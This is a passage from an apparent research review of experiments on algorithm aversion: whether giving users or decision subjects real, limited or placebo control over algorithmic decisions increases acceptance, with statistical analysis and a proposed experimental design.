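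Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people would still care about control if they understood the model. They showed about half of the participants graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, raises or lowers the forecast. Among participants who had to choose, 64% of those who saw the graphs chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't, a difference that chance could explain. People who saw the graphs also made slightly more accurate forecasts, but the researchers calculate that they would have needed nearly 1,300 participants to reliably detect an effect that small. So explanations may help a little. The graphs described the model in general, and participants may not have studied them. Guo and Chen's students found an online diagnosis much more credible when it came with an explanation, but that explanation was about the particular diagnosis.

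The table compares how tight the limits were, by setting each one against the algorithm's average error.

| Experiment and limit | Limit as a share of the algorithm's average error | Chose the algorithm when they could not adjust it | Chose it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first experiment, 10 percentiles | 57% | 32% | 76% |
| Second experiment, 10 percentiles | 57% | 47% | 71% |
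| Second experiment, 5 percentiles | 29% | 47% | 71% |
| Second experiment, 2 percentiles | 11% | 47% | 68% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues, €5 | 37% | 44% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues, 50 bicycles | 63% | 51% | 74% |

The increases in the two German experiments are close to those in Dietvorst and colleagues' second experiment, but neither German experiment used a limit nearly as tight as 2 percentiles. Experiments on several tasks now support the finding that some control increases uptake. The evidence that a tiny amount is enough still comes mostly from one task and one group of researchers.

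### Changing the result or changing the model

In all of these cases, users had outcome control, the power to change an algorithm's result. An organisation could instead offer process control, influence over how the algorithm reaches its result, for example by letting users choose its inputs or model. An official in the benefit office might help choose the software that scores disability claims but be unable to change a particular claimant's score from 41 to 50. If process control increased uptake as much as outcome control, users would not need authority over individual decisions.

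Gubaydullina and colleagues tested this with a third group of students. Those who chose the algorithm could decide once, at the start, how much weight it should give to investors' mood, one of the four factors. In this group 58% chose the algorithm, compared with 44% in the group that had no influence, but chance could account for the difference (p = 0.14). The researchers conclude that people want the final say over results and that general influence over the process is not enough.

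The data do not justify such a firm conclusion. With only 52 or 53 people in each group, the gap between 58% and the 69% who chose the algorithm with adjustable results could also be due to chance. The comparison was uneven too, because students could adjust the results ten times but the input only once, and they had read that this factor affected the price less than the other three. Some may have thought the choice was trivial.

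Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, looked at more kinds of process control and found that people were more willing to use a model if they could choose which algorithm the researchers trained, but not if they could change its inputs. Having both process and outcome control made people no more willing than having just one. This resembles the result with 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, where more influence added little once people had some.

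Cheng and Chouldechova only partly replicated the effect of outcome control with participants from Mechanical Turk and Prolific, another online platform. In *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), they discuss how hard it is to repeat such experiments with online participants. Most of the people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments also came from Mechanical Turk, so there is reason for some caution about the size of the effect.

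Even so, the result about choosing the training algorithm matters for Chugunova and Sele's question, because someone who picks the algorithm has real influence but cannot decide any single forecast. If she is more willing to rely on the model anyway, then authority over individual results is not strictly necessary, at least for users. Control over inputs did not work, so not every kind of participation does, and the experiments do not explain the difference. Perhaps people see choosing an algorithm as similar to choosing an adviser.

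Process control may also have a practical advantage. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), forecasters who can choose a model or set its parameters are often more satisfied and make fewer adjustments afterwards. They are often good at avoiding the worst models, though they do not always pick the best one.

### An algorithm or another person

Chugunova and Sele went on to test their own hypothesis in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024). In autumn 2021, they asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to forecast American students' maths results. This time, participants chose between a statistical model and another person who had done the task before, rather than between the model and their own judgement.

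Each participant forecast 20 results in four blocks of five and chose a source before each block. They knew that the model and the other person were equally accurate on average, each missing by 15 to 20 percentiles. The researchers had selected the human forecasts so that they never differed from the model's by more than 2 percentiles. For 108 people, the source's recommendation became their official forecast. The other 184 saw the recommendation and could change it by any amount. One randomly chosen forecast earned each participant up to 15 Swiss francs.

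Under full delegation in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people chose the algorithm over an equally good human in 66% of cases, even though they could not correct it. This is compatible with Dietvorst and colleagues' results, where only 32% or 47% chose a model they could not change, because the alternatives differed. Dietvorst's participants could keep the decision by rejecting the model, while people under full delegation had to give it to either the algorithm or the human. We therefore can't tell from the 66% whether they would rather have kept the decision.

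When people could adjust the recommendation, the algorithm's share of choices rose by 7 percentage points. Sele and Chugunova take this as evidence that keeping a human in the loop makes people more willing to use an algorithm. The rise is much smaller than the 21 to 44 points in the table, as one would expect, because people could adjust the recommendation whether it came from the algorithm or from a person. Being able to adjust it could therefore favour the algorithm only if people valued this more with an algorithm than with a person. In Dietvorst and colleagues' supplementary experiment, people valued it about equally in both cases.

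The 7-point rise may well be real, but it is not firmly established. Sele and Chugunova report p = 0.01, which means that chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one in a hundred experiments. Treating all 1,168 choices as independent gives about that figure, but they came from only 292 people, who made four choices each, and someone who picks the algorithm once is likely to pick it again. In fact, the rise came largely from people who chose the algorithm every time. If each person had made the same choice all four times, the p-value would be about 0.2, and the correct figure lies somewhere between 0.01 and 0.2. Sele and Chugunova also report a regression and a comparison of the two groups' patterns of choice that support their conclusion.

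Besides having the right to adjust, people in one group knew that they had a 40% chance of receiving the source they had not chosen, so their choice mattered less than the other group's. This difference could have affected the choices in either direction. The researchers included the 40% chance to test whether people are better at correcting a source they prefer, and found no good evidence that they are.

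### Why the forecasts got worse

The people who could adjust recommendations made slightly worse forecasts, missing by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 under full delegation (p = 0.04). Since both groups received almost identical recommendations, the adjustments are the obvious explanation. People changed 63% of the recommendations, and the average change was 6.9 percentiles, counting unchanged recommendations as zero.

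These changes were largely guesswork, since participants had the same nine facts as the model, no training in how to weigh them and no feedback. They also didn't focus on the recommendations that most needed correcting. Sele and Chugunova looked separately at the worst quarter of the recommendations, which missed by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of the others, and the changes they made were smaller (9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3).

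This probably happened because participants could not recognize the worst mistakes. A forecast misses by 26 percentiles when a student does much better or worse than her profile suggests, and participants could see only the profile. Someone who knew the student might have done better. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that large adjustments can improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks. An official has such information if she has read a medical letter that the scoring software never received. Without it, she is in the same position as the participants in Zurich.

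When people changed a recommendation, they also changed it less if it came from the algorithm than if it came from the other person, which Sele and Chugunova interpret as automation bias. After these changes, forecasts based on the algorithm missed by 18.3 percentiles and those based on the other person by 17.7, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Participants' confidence did not match their performance. Those who could make adjustments rated their confidence in their forecasts at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 among those who delegated fully. Most people in both groups thought a human should almost always monitor algorithms that make important decisions. They may not have known that human changes can reduce accuracy, or they may have thought the loss was acceptable.

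### Giving up control for a better result

*Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments, with 841 people in total, on investment and dating. Participants chose between an algorithm and a human after reading how much control each would leave them and how good a result each would bring. This made the trade-off between control and quality explicit, whereas nobody told the participants in Zurich that control would reduce their accuracy.

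In the first experiment, 211 adults in the UK imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income. The algorithm and the human expert each came in four versions, which combined one of two levels of control with an expected return of either 3% or 21%. Each version either left the participant the "final say" or made the decision and transferred the money from her bank account automatically. A participant might therefore have to choose between an expert who only gave advice and an algorithm that would decide for her but was expected to earn seven times as much.

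The average answer was 3.75 on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), close enough to the neutral midpoint of 4 that chance could explain the difference. Across the three experiments, Schaap and colleagues found little sign that people reject algorithms by default. Control and better results both influenced the choice, and which mattered more depended on the context. Three earlier experiments by the same group, with 1,192 people in the UK, had described only one decision-maker to each participant. Acceptance in those experiments also depended much more on control and expected benefits than on whether the decision-maker was human.

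If a better result can compensate for a loss of control, there is no fixed minimum of authority that users must keep. People may need to be able to adjust an algorithm that is only slightly better than they are, but may accept a far better one without that control. But these experiments do not show how much better the result must be. A return of 21% is very high when the global stock market averages about 10%, and the participants were not investing any money. The version that gave users no control also took money from their accounts without asking, which many people would dislike whether a person or an algorithm made the decision.

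When they could not adjust the model, most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned it down, even though it was more accurate than they were and they had real money at stake. But they knew only the model's average error, not their own, so they could not tell how much accuracy they were giving up.

### When higher uptake outweighs worse forecasts

If an organisation lets people adjust an algorithm, more of them will probably use it, but some will make its forecasts worse. Whether average accuracy improves depends on how many people start to use the algorithm, how much better it is than their own judgement and how much error the adjustments add.

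Suppose that an organisation employs 100 forecasters. On their own they miss by 24.5 percentiles, and with the unchanged model they miss by 18.2, as in the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues. Suppose also that 47 of them use the model when they cannot adjust it and 71 when they can, as in the second experiment. Without adjustment, the average miss is:

(47 × 18.2 + 53 × 24.5) ÷ 100 = 21.5 percentiles

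Now the organisation allows adjustments, and these add 1 percentile to the average miss of everyone who uses the model:

(71 × 19.2 + 29 × 24.5) ÷ 100 = 20.7 percentiles

The forecasts are better overall, although every forecaster who was already using the model now does slightly worse. If the adjustments added 3 percentiles instead, the average miss would be 22.2, and the organisation would have done better to forbid adjustments.

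The break-even point is easy to calculate. Of the 71 people who use the adjustable model, 24 are new users, or about 34%. Only they benefit from the model's advantage of 6.3 percentiles over unaided judgement, while all 71 suffer from the adjustments. So allowing adjustments improves accuracy as long as:

added error < the algorithm's advantage × new users as a share of all users

Here, the benefit of higher uptake is 6.3 × 0.34, or about 2.1 percentiles. In Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment, people who adjusted the model within a limit of 10 percentiles did no worse than people who left it alone, so allowing limited adjustments would be clearly worthwhile. People who adjusted it freely missed by about 2.1 percentiles more, which would cancel almost all of that benefit. These numbers are only illustrative, because they combine figures from two experiments, and people chose their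 own methods in one of them. But the example shows why a tight limit can be valuable even when users would be equally happy with a loose one.

The same calculation can be done for the share price experiment using figures from that study alone. The algorithm's forecasts missed by about €4.90 less than the students' own, and about 36% of its users were new. Adjustments could therefore add as much as about €1.76 to the average error of the algorithm's users before they cancelled the gain from the new users. They added only €0.12. Across all students, the average miss was €15.14 when they could adjust the algorithm's forecasts and €16.18 when they could not.

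In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the algorithm was only as accurate as the person people could choose instead. Higher uptake therefore could not improve accuracy, and any error that people's adjustments added reduced it. Even if the alternative had been 6.3 percentiles worse, a rise in uptake from 66% to 73% would have offset only about 0.6 percentiles of added error. The adjustments added that much, so the organisation would have gained nothing.

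An organisation could avoid this trade-off if users were satisfied with a control that did nothing, because their adjustments could not make the forecasts worse. Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest that researchers test this by giving users only the illusion of control.

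## Does control that changes nothing work as well as control that does?

When people first decide whether to use an algorithm, a control that does nothing would probably attract them as much as a real one, because they haven't tried it yet and can only go by what they believe about it. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first two experiments, people chose whether to use the model before adjusting any forecasts. They would have had no reason to choose differently if the researchers had secretly planned to ignore every adjustment.

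It is much less clear how long such a belief survives once people use the control, and how they react when they lose it. The closest evidence comes from studies of lotteries, social media feeds and fair procedures, and little of it measures whether people rely on an algorithm.

### Choosing a lottery ticket

In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as an expectation of succeeding more often than the objective odds warrant. Langer predicted that people would become overconfident when a game of chance resembled a game of skill, for example by letting them make a choice or play against a nervous opponent.

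In one of Langer's studies, an experimenter sold lottery tickets to people at their workplaces. Some buyers picked a ticket and others took the one they were given. Before the draw, those who had picked wanted nearly four and a half times as much money to part with their ticket, according to *The Deployment of Personal Luck*. Clark and Wohl (2021) describe another of her studies, which varied how involved people were by having some deal with their ticket over several days and others only on the day they bought it. Langer then offered to exchange it for a ticket in a lottery with obviously better odds. The more involved group were more confident of winning, and 64% of them kept their ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

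However, people may refuse to give up a ticket for other reasons, such as liking the picture on it or dreading that it will win after they let it go. Bar-Hillel and Neter gave students lottery tickets, then offered them a different ticket plus a little money in exchange. Fewer than half agreed, but more than 90% accepted the same offer with pens. Further experiments ruled out the explanation that students overrated their own ticket's chances, and Bar-Hillel and Neter attribute the reluctance to possible regret.

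Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested the effect of choice more directly in 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances. In the first experiment, 794 people either picked three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of their numbers. They rated how likely they felt they were to win on a nine-point scale, and those who picked averaged 5.49 while the others averaged 5.45. In another experiment, people could bet up to 50 cents on a single number, and they bet 21 cents on average whether they had chosen the number or been given it.

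Klusowski and colleagues had expected to confirm the illusion, and they offer an explanation for why it sometimes seems to appear. Some people privately believe that one ticket is luckier, perhaps the middle one of three, even after an experimenter tells them that all three have the same chance. If they can choose, they take that ticket and rate their chances highly. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, most of them get a different one. The choosers therefore rate their chances higher on average, even though choosing didn't change anyone's beliefs about the tickets.

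This is good evidence that the act of choosing does not by itself make people believe they have control. It is less informative about the official in the benefit office, because the lottery players' instructions implied that their choice was useless, whereas her employer may have told her that her corrections count.

### A slider that shuffled the feed

Social media platforms offer users settings whose effects are hard to check. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), which shares its title with Langer's paper, Vaccaro and colleagues ran an interview study and an online study with settings that either worked or did not. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. They also often blamed themselves when the feed did not match their expectations, even if the setting was random. People who blame themselves may take a long time to discover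 that a setting doesn't work.

One of these settings was a slider that supposedly adjusted how popular the posts were but actually randomised them. It raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, compared with having no setting. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, repeated the test with a sample of US adults. In spring 2023, 762 people browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had no setting. Others had a working popularity slider, a placebo slider that showed them different portions of a shuffled feed, or a button that only swapped the first two threads.

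The effect was far smaller this time. The largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, and the researchers estimated a 96% probability that it was below 0.45 points. Follow-up experiments with Twitter users, most of them recruited separately, also found only small effects.

Part of the reason is that many people ignored the slider. Only 28% of those with the placebo and 32% of those with the working version touched it. Among people who used the placebo, the estimated probability of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were also more satisfied. The working slider had no clear advantage over the placebo. But participants chose whether to use a slider, so users may have differed from non-users in ways the statistical adjustments missed.

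Hsu and colleagues also tried to find out why a placebo might work. The swap button did not make people noticeably more satisfied, which suggests that enjoyment of clicking is not the reason. A shuffled feed without a setting did no better than a chronological one, so a preference for random feeds does not seem to explain the effect either. Nor does the value of having a control in reserve, since people in the follow-up experiments who had a slider but did not use it felt more in control but were no more satisfied. The best remaining explanation is that people expected the slider to improve the feed and then judged the feed accordingly.

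The original placebo may also have offered a real benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues showed ten posts at a time, so moving even the random slider brought up new posts for anyone bored by the first ten. Hsu and colleagues let everyone scroll for more, and they suggest this as one reason their slider added so little.

The feed experiments are limited evidence about algorithm aversion because people browsing idly for a minute have little reason to use a control or check that it works. Someone whose bonus depends on a forecast, or who signs a refusal, has much more reason to do both.

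Expectations can also change how people judge an AI system. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) and related experiments, researchers told people that an AI was adapting a task to them when no such AI existed. According to Hsu and colleagues, people who believed in the AI thought they performed better at anagram puzzles and felt more immersed in games. These experiments don't test nominal involvement, because they misled people about the machine's abilities rather than about their own power over it.

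### Paying to decide

People may want authority even when it cannot get them a better result. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people valued control over a project whose result also affected someone else. Most participants valued the right to decide at more than it could earn them.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, developed a simpler measure and used it with 1,422 people online. Each participant first made ten choices between two lotteries. The researchers varied the top prize in one lottery to estimate the prize at which she would like both equally. They then measured how much she would pay to choose between those two lotteries herself instead of having another person choose for her. Because she liked both equally, choosing could not get her a lottery she preferred.

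About 54% would pay something to choose, 19% would pay nothing, and 27% would pay to have the other person choose. On average, participants valued the right to choose at about 5% of the total value they expected from the decision. The average was similar among the half of participants whose lottery choices had been highly consistent, so errors in finding the point of indifference probably do not explain it.

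This may help to explain why a limit of 2 percentiles worked nearly as well as 10 for Dietvorst's participants. If people value having the final say for its own sake, they may care little about how much it lets them change. It also suggests that some people would rather not have the final say, so an organisation that gives every member of staff a veto will be imposing it on some of them.

When Freundt and colleagues also replaced the other person with a coin toss, the average value people placed on choosing fell by half, although 47% would still pay to choose. So people seem to mind less when the decision goes to an impersonal process than to someone else. This fits Sele and Chugunova's finding that most people who had to delegate the whole decision picked the algorithm over another person. But a coin has no skill, and people may not think of an algorithm as a coin.

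*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) points to a different motive, the desire for self-reliance. Its experiments in France and Japan separated this from the desire for independence from other people and the desire for power, and only self-reliance mattered significantly. If so, it should matter little who or what takes over the decision. The coin toss result suggests that it does matter, so researchers have not settled what people value about deciding.

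In all of these experiments, the right to decide was real. People would presumably pay just as much for a fake right if they believed it was real, but those who wanted self-reliance would not get it.

### Being heard

Claimants may expect a chance to put their case, but they do not usually expect to make the decision about their own benefit. Researchers on fair procedures call this chance "voice". It is a form of process control, and an organisation can offer it without intending to listen.

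In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested whether voice matters when it cannot change the decision. Students worked on a task towards a goal set by the experimenter. Some could give their opinion before the goal was set, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who could not speak did. Feeling in control explained some, but not all, of the benefit of voice.

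This study comes closer than the lotteries or the feeds to testing involvement that people know is nominal. The students judged the procedure fairer with such involvement than without it, but less fair than when their involvement might have had an effect. But someone can think a procedure is fair and still prefer not to use it.

The opportunity to speak may matter more than speaking. *Action or opportunity* reports a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates in which having the opportunity predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, and using it did not. This contrasts with Hsu and colleagues' result that an unused slider made nobody more satisfied, but satisfaction is a different outcome from fairness. An invitation to speak is a sign of how someone is treating you, so it can make a procedure seem fairer even if you decline it, whereas an unused slider leaves the posts unchanged.

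Giving people a say can also backfire. Folger (1977), in *Distributive and Procedural Justice*, studied people who received unfairly low pay and let some of them give their opinion about it. Doing so could make them more resentful if their pay then failed to improve. People who have had a say may conclude that nobody listened, instead of blaming the system for a bad result as they could have done without one.

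A refused claimant is especially likely to draw that conclusion. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 samples and found that the fairness of a procedure affects people's reactions more when the outcome is bad. People who get what they want have less reason to ask how the decision was made. Apparent human involvement would therefore help an organisation most with the people it refuses, who also have the strongest motive to find out whether the involvement was real. Brockner and Wiesenfeld also note that fair outcomes matter more for satisfaction with the result, while fair procedures matter more for people's opinion of the institution. So if claimants discovered that their official could not change anything, this might mainly damage the benefit office's reputation.

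### Separating belief from authority

These findings are easier to compare with some notation. Let A be acceptance, such as the share of people who choose an algorithm. Let b be 1 if people believe that a human has authority over the outcome and 0 if they do not, and let r be 1 if a human really has that authority and 0 if not. E[A | b, r] is then average acceptance for a given combination of belief and reality. The effect of belief alone is:

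E[A | b=1, r=0] − E[A | b=0, r=0]

The effect of real authority, with belief held fixed, is:

E[A | b=1, r=1] − E[A | b=1, r=0]

Together, they give the difference between real authority that people believe in and an open lack of authority. Dietvorst and colleagues measured this total when they found that uptake rose from 47% to 68% if people could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles. People chose before using the model, when their authority was real but could not yet have affected anything, so the entire rise of 21 percentage points must have come from what they believed.

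In a single encounter, real authority can affect acceptance only if people notice its effects. For example, an official may see the score change after she corrects it, or a claimant may win an appeal. But a claimant will be happier when a human changes a refusal into an award because she got the money. To find out whether people value authority itself, researchers have to compare people who received the same outcome.

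Decision subjects have few chances to find such traces. Suppose a claimant is 80% sure that the official who reviews appeals has real power. An official with real power overturns one refusal in ten, and an official without it overturns none. If the claimant appeals and loses, her confidence should fall only to about 78%, because nine out of ten appeals fail even when the power is real. It would take 14 failed appeals in a row to bring her confidence below 50%, and hardly anyone makes that many. A welfare charity that handles hundreds of cases could find out much sooner whether the official has real power.

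Some users would also struggle to tell whether their control was real. The 2-percentile limit on adjustments gave Dietvorst's participants so little influence over their bonus that they could hardly have told from the bonus alone whether their adjustments counted. Control that changes the result only slightly may feel the same as control that changes nothing, unless the system shows the final result next to what the user entered.

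### When people find out

There is less evidence about people who discover that their control was not real. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a Facebook setting that appeared to restrict information to friends, although Facebook still shared it with outside apps those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. Hsu and colleagues also suggest that disappointment with such settings can affect how people see settings that work. For instance, some people believe they still see personalised ads after turning them off. Hsu and colleagues call this a possible "nocebo" effect, in which low expectations make a working control seem worse.

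People also notice when they lose a control. In *PILOT* (2025), a small user study of tools for shaping social media feeds, five participants moved from a more capable set of controls to a simpler one, and four of them named a removed feature they wanted back. Of the five who used the simpler set first, three preferred it. Participants cared less about the number of controls than about whether they could predict what an action would do and see its effect on the feed. This is evidence against empty controls in long-term use, because they have no effect to predict or see.

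These examples suggest that exposure is harmful, but none of them isolates its effect. Facebook's users lost privacy as well as their belief in a setting, and the participants in *PILOT* lost features that worked. To measure how people react to the discovery itself, a researcher would have to reveal the truth to randomly chosen people and keep everything else the same.

### The missing experiment

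The forecasting task that Dietvorst and colleagues used would suit such an experiment because the control is easy to fake and the alternatives are clear. Participants would choose between their own forecasts and a model's before each of several rounds. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of four groups.

| Group | What the researchers tell participants about adjusting the model | What happens to the adjustments |
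|---|---|---|
| No control | They cannot adjust it | There are none |
| Open gesture | They can enter adjustments, but these will not count | The researchers ignore them |
| Empty control | Their adjustments will count | The researchers ignore them |
| Real control | Their adjustments will count | The adjusted forecasts become official |

The open gesture is needed because an empty control gives people both something to do and the belief that it counts. If people with the open gesture chose the model more often than people with no control, taking part would have some value even without authority. This is possible, since patients sometimes benefit from a placebo even when they know it is one. Comparing the empty control with the open gesture would isolate the effect of belief, because participants in both groups enter adjustments that do not count. Comparing the real control with the empty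 one would isolate the effect of real authority.

In the first round, the last two groups should choose the model equally often, because they have seen and heard the same things. From the second round on, the result should depend on how much they can see. The researchers could show half of each group the official forecast next to the number they entered, and the other half only their bonus. If real authority works through effects that people notice, the gap between the real and empty controls should grow among people who see the official forecasts and stay small among the rest. If the gap stayed small in both halves, people would be satisfied with a control even when they could see that it did nothing.

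Before the final round, the researchers would tell a random half of the empty-control group that their adjustments had never counted. They would also tell half of the real-control group that theirs had, in case people react to any message about the control. They would then offer everyone a control that works. If the people who learned that their control was empty accepted this offer less often than people who had never had any control, that would be strong evidence of the resentment that Folger described. It would also mean that an organisation could do worse by pretending to give people control and being found out than by openly giving them none.

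The empty control requires researchers to lie to participants, which many economics laboratories forbid. Researchers could instead tell participants the true chance that their adjustments will count, and set it at 100%, 50%, 10% or zero for different groups. If a 10% chance raised uptake almost as much as certainty, people would be content with very weak authority even when they knew it was weak. This design would show how strongly people must believe that their adjustments will count for uptake to rise, but not what happens after a deception.

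### How many people it would take

Sele and Chugunova's experiment gives an idea of the size of effect to plan for. Uptake there rose from 66% to 73% when people could adjust the recommendations. To detect a difference between two such shares, p₁ and p₂, with one choice per person, each group needs about this many people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With proportions of 0.66 and 0.73, the expression in square brackets is 0.4215 and the squared difference is 0.0049, so each group needs about 675 people, or 2,700 for four groups.

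Fewer people would be enough if each made several choices. If the correlation between one person's choices were 0.5, four choices would provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and each group would need about 420 people. But later choices could not replace the first-round comparison, because by then people would have experience of the control.

The effect of having any control would be easier to detect if people chose between the model and their own forecasts. Researchers would need only about 85 people per group to detect the rise Dietvorst found, from 47% to 68%. But if an empty control produced two thirds of that rise, uptake would be 61% with empty control and 68% with real control, and researchers would need about 730 people per group to detect the difference.

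Showing that an empty control works as well as a real one would take even more people. The researchers would have to decide in advance the largest gap they would ignore and then show that the true gap was smaller. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small study can easily miss one. If two groups both chose the model about 70% of the time, ruling out a gap of five percentage points in either direction would take roughly 1,440 people in each group.

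The same design would be harder to use with decision subjects because they don't enter adjustments. Researchers could have participants submit applications over many rounds, with an official who either can or cannot overturn the software's refusals. But if successful appeals are as rare as in the example above, most participants would finish the experiment without seeing a successful appeal.

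## Does a human in the loop reassure the people a decision is about?

Unlike a user who can adjust an algorithm's forecast, a disability claimant has to rely on someone else to control the decision. The official who signs her refusal may have the power to change it, but the claimant cannot make the official use that power and usually cannot see whether the official considered doing so. A human in the loop can therefore reassure the claimant only if she believes that this person will use their authority, and use it well.

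In two experiments, people did not think a decision was fairer when a human reviewed what the algorithm had done. In others, however, they preferred a process in which a human judged the algorithm's output and then made the decision. In some studies, accuracy, the right to appeal or getting the result they wanted mattered much more to people than the human's role.

### A person's own control and a colleague's

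*The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) compared a person's own control over an AI system with control by a third party. Its 181 participants acted as a team leader and rated how well three applicants fitted a job. They gave a first rating, saw a recommendation from a fictional AI system and then gave a final rating. One group did only this. A second group could first set the system's priorities, such as how much to value work experience, and choose whether it should consider applicants' photographs. The third group read that the recommendation came from a colleague who had used the system, and the fourth read that an experienced colleague had verified the system's recommendations.

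The researchers measured how far people moved towards the recommendation:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) ÷ (recommendation − first rating)

Someone who first rates an applicant at 60, sees a recommendation of 80 and settles on 66 gives the advice a weight of 0.3. The average weight was 0.06 for people with no extra control, 0.30 for those who could set the system's priorities, 0.25 when a colleague had used the system and 0.33 when a colleague had verified its recommendations.

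Only the verified recommendations did significantly better than the basic version after Zysk and colleagues corrected for four comparisons (p = 0.011, with a threshold of 0.0125). The result for participants who chose their own settings narrowly missed that threshold (p = 0.023), and a direct comparison found almost no difference between them and the two colleague groups, so this is not evidence that a colleague's check works better than one's own control. The main result is fragile because the weight of advice can take extreme values when someone's first rating is already close to the recommendation, and a few such answers can shift a group's average. The reported test statistics also correspond to a sample of 187 people rather than 181.

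The settings in the second group had no effect, because the researchers had written every recommendation in advance. They told participants so only at the end. The group is therefore a rough test of giving people control that changes nothing, although the settings concerned the system's inputs and everyone kept the final say over the rating. If the increase of 0.24 is real, people used the advice more just because they believed they had shaped the system, at least over three decisions.

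A colleague's control may reassure a team leader in a way that an official's control doesn't reassure a claimant. Zysk and colleagues use the psychologist Albert Bandura's distinction between personal agency, in which you control a situation yourself, and proxy agency, in which other people control it on your behalf. A colleague who checks a hiring tool is a plausible proxy for a team leader, because both presumably want to hire someone good. The official in the benefit office is a worse proxy for the claimant, because she works for the office and may care more about clearing files or avoiding mistaken awards than about this claimant's case. The team leaders could also ignore the recommendation whatever their colleague had done, whereas the claimant has to accept the refusal or appeal.

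### When staff review what the algorithm decided

In most experiments on decision subjects, participants read about someone else's case. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, led people to believe the decision was about them. In early 2019 they recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where a "Master" qualification gives access to better-paid tasks. The researchers described an experimental algorithm for awarding the qualification, asked for each worker's ID and then gave the worker a randomly chosen result of pass or fail, presented as the real decision.

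Some participants read that the algorithm made the final decision, while others read that staff would consider the algorithm's decision "on a case-by-case basis". Participants were not told whether staff could overturn the result, though they may have assumed that staff could.

In the 579 responses analysed, this review made no significant difference to how fair people thought the process was. The estimated gain was 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and the margin of error rules out a gain of much more than 0.3. Failing lowered the fairness rating by 1.04 points. Learning that the algorithm had an error rate of 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men lowered it by about 0.4.

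Participants may not have taken the staff review seriously. The message announcing the result mentioned only the algorithm, and it arrived during the survey, so participants could not have thought that staff spent long on the case. Wang and colleagues suspect that some people did not believe the description. Participants also disagreed about whether humans should be involved. One wrote that the process needed human oversight to be fairer, while another thought it was fair because an Amazon employee could not introduce human error. If such views roughly balance, the average rating can stay the same even though individuals care about human involvement.

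The review may also have affected participants differently depending on whether they passed or failed. Among those who saw an algorithm with similar error rates for all groups, the review raised the estimated fairness rating by about 0.2 points for those who passed and lowered it by about 0.2 for those who failed. The difference between these two effects just missed the usual threshold for significance, so it could easily be due to chance. But it doesn't support the idea that a human in the loop is especially reassuring to people who are refused. A refusal that staff have reviewed may even feel worse, because it suggests that a person agreed with it.

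Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave the human more explicit powers. Their 267 participants read about a bank that had refused Kim a loan to buy a house or go on holiday, and rated how fair the bank's procedure was. In one version, an AI system made every decision. In the other, the AI system decided the cases where its confidence was high, and in the rest "a human oversees the decision and makes the final verdict".

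Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed (p = 0.95), and the researchers calculated that their data were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference as if it did. With roughly 130 people in each group, the study could still have missed an effect smaller than about a third of a standard deviation.

The human in this scenario could change the result only in some cases, and participants did not learn whether Kim's was one of them. They could reasonably have assumed that the AI had rejected Kim on its own. If such a system is confident about nine applications in ten, nine applicants in ten get the same decision as they would under full automation. So the experiment provides little evidence about how people react when a human decides the case they are judging.

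Participants cared much more about whether Kim could appeal. Some read that the bank allowed no appeal, others that Kim could object and send new information for the same AI system to reconsider, and others that a human would make a new decision on appeal. Both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem clearly fairer than no appeal, and they improved perceived fairness about as much as each other (the difference was not significant, p = 0.45). An exploratory analysis suggested a difference in how ethical the two seemed.

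But neither kind of appeal convinced people that Kim had a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for voice was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when the AI system reconsidered and −0.65 when a human did. In their comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement. Some of them had already read that a human oversaw the uncertain cases, but they evidently didn't think that was enough.

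### When a human judges the output and decides

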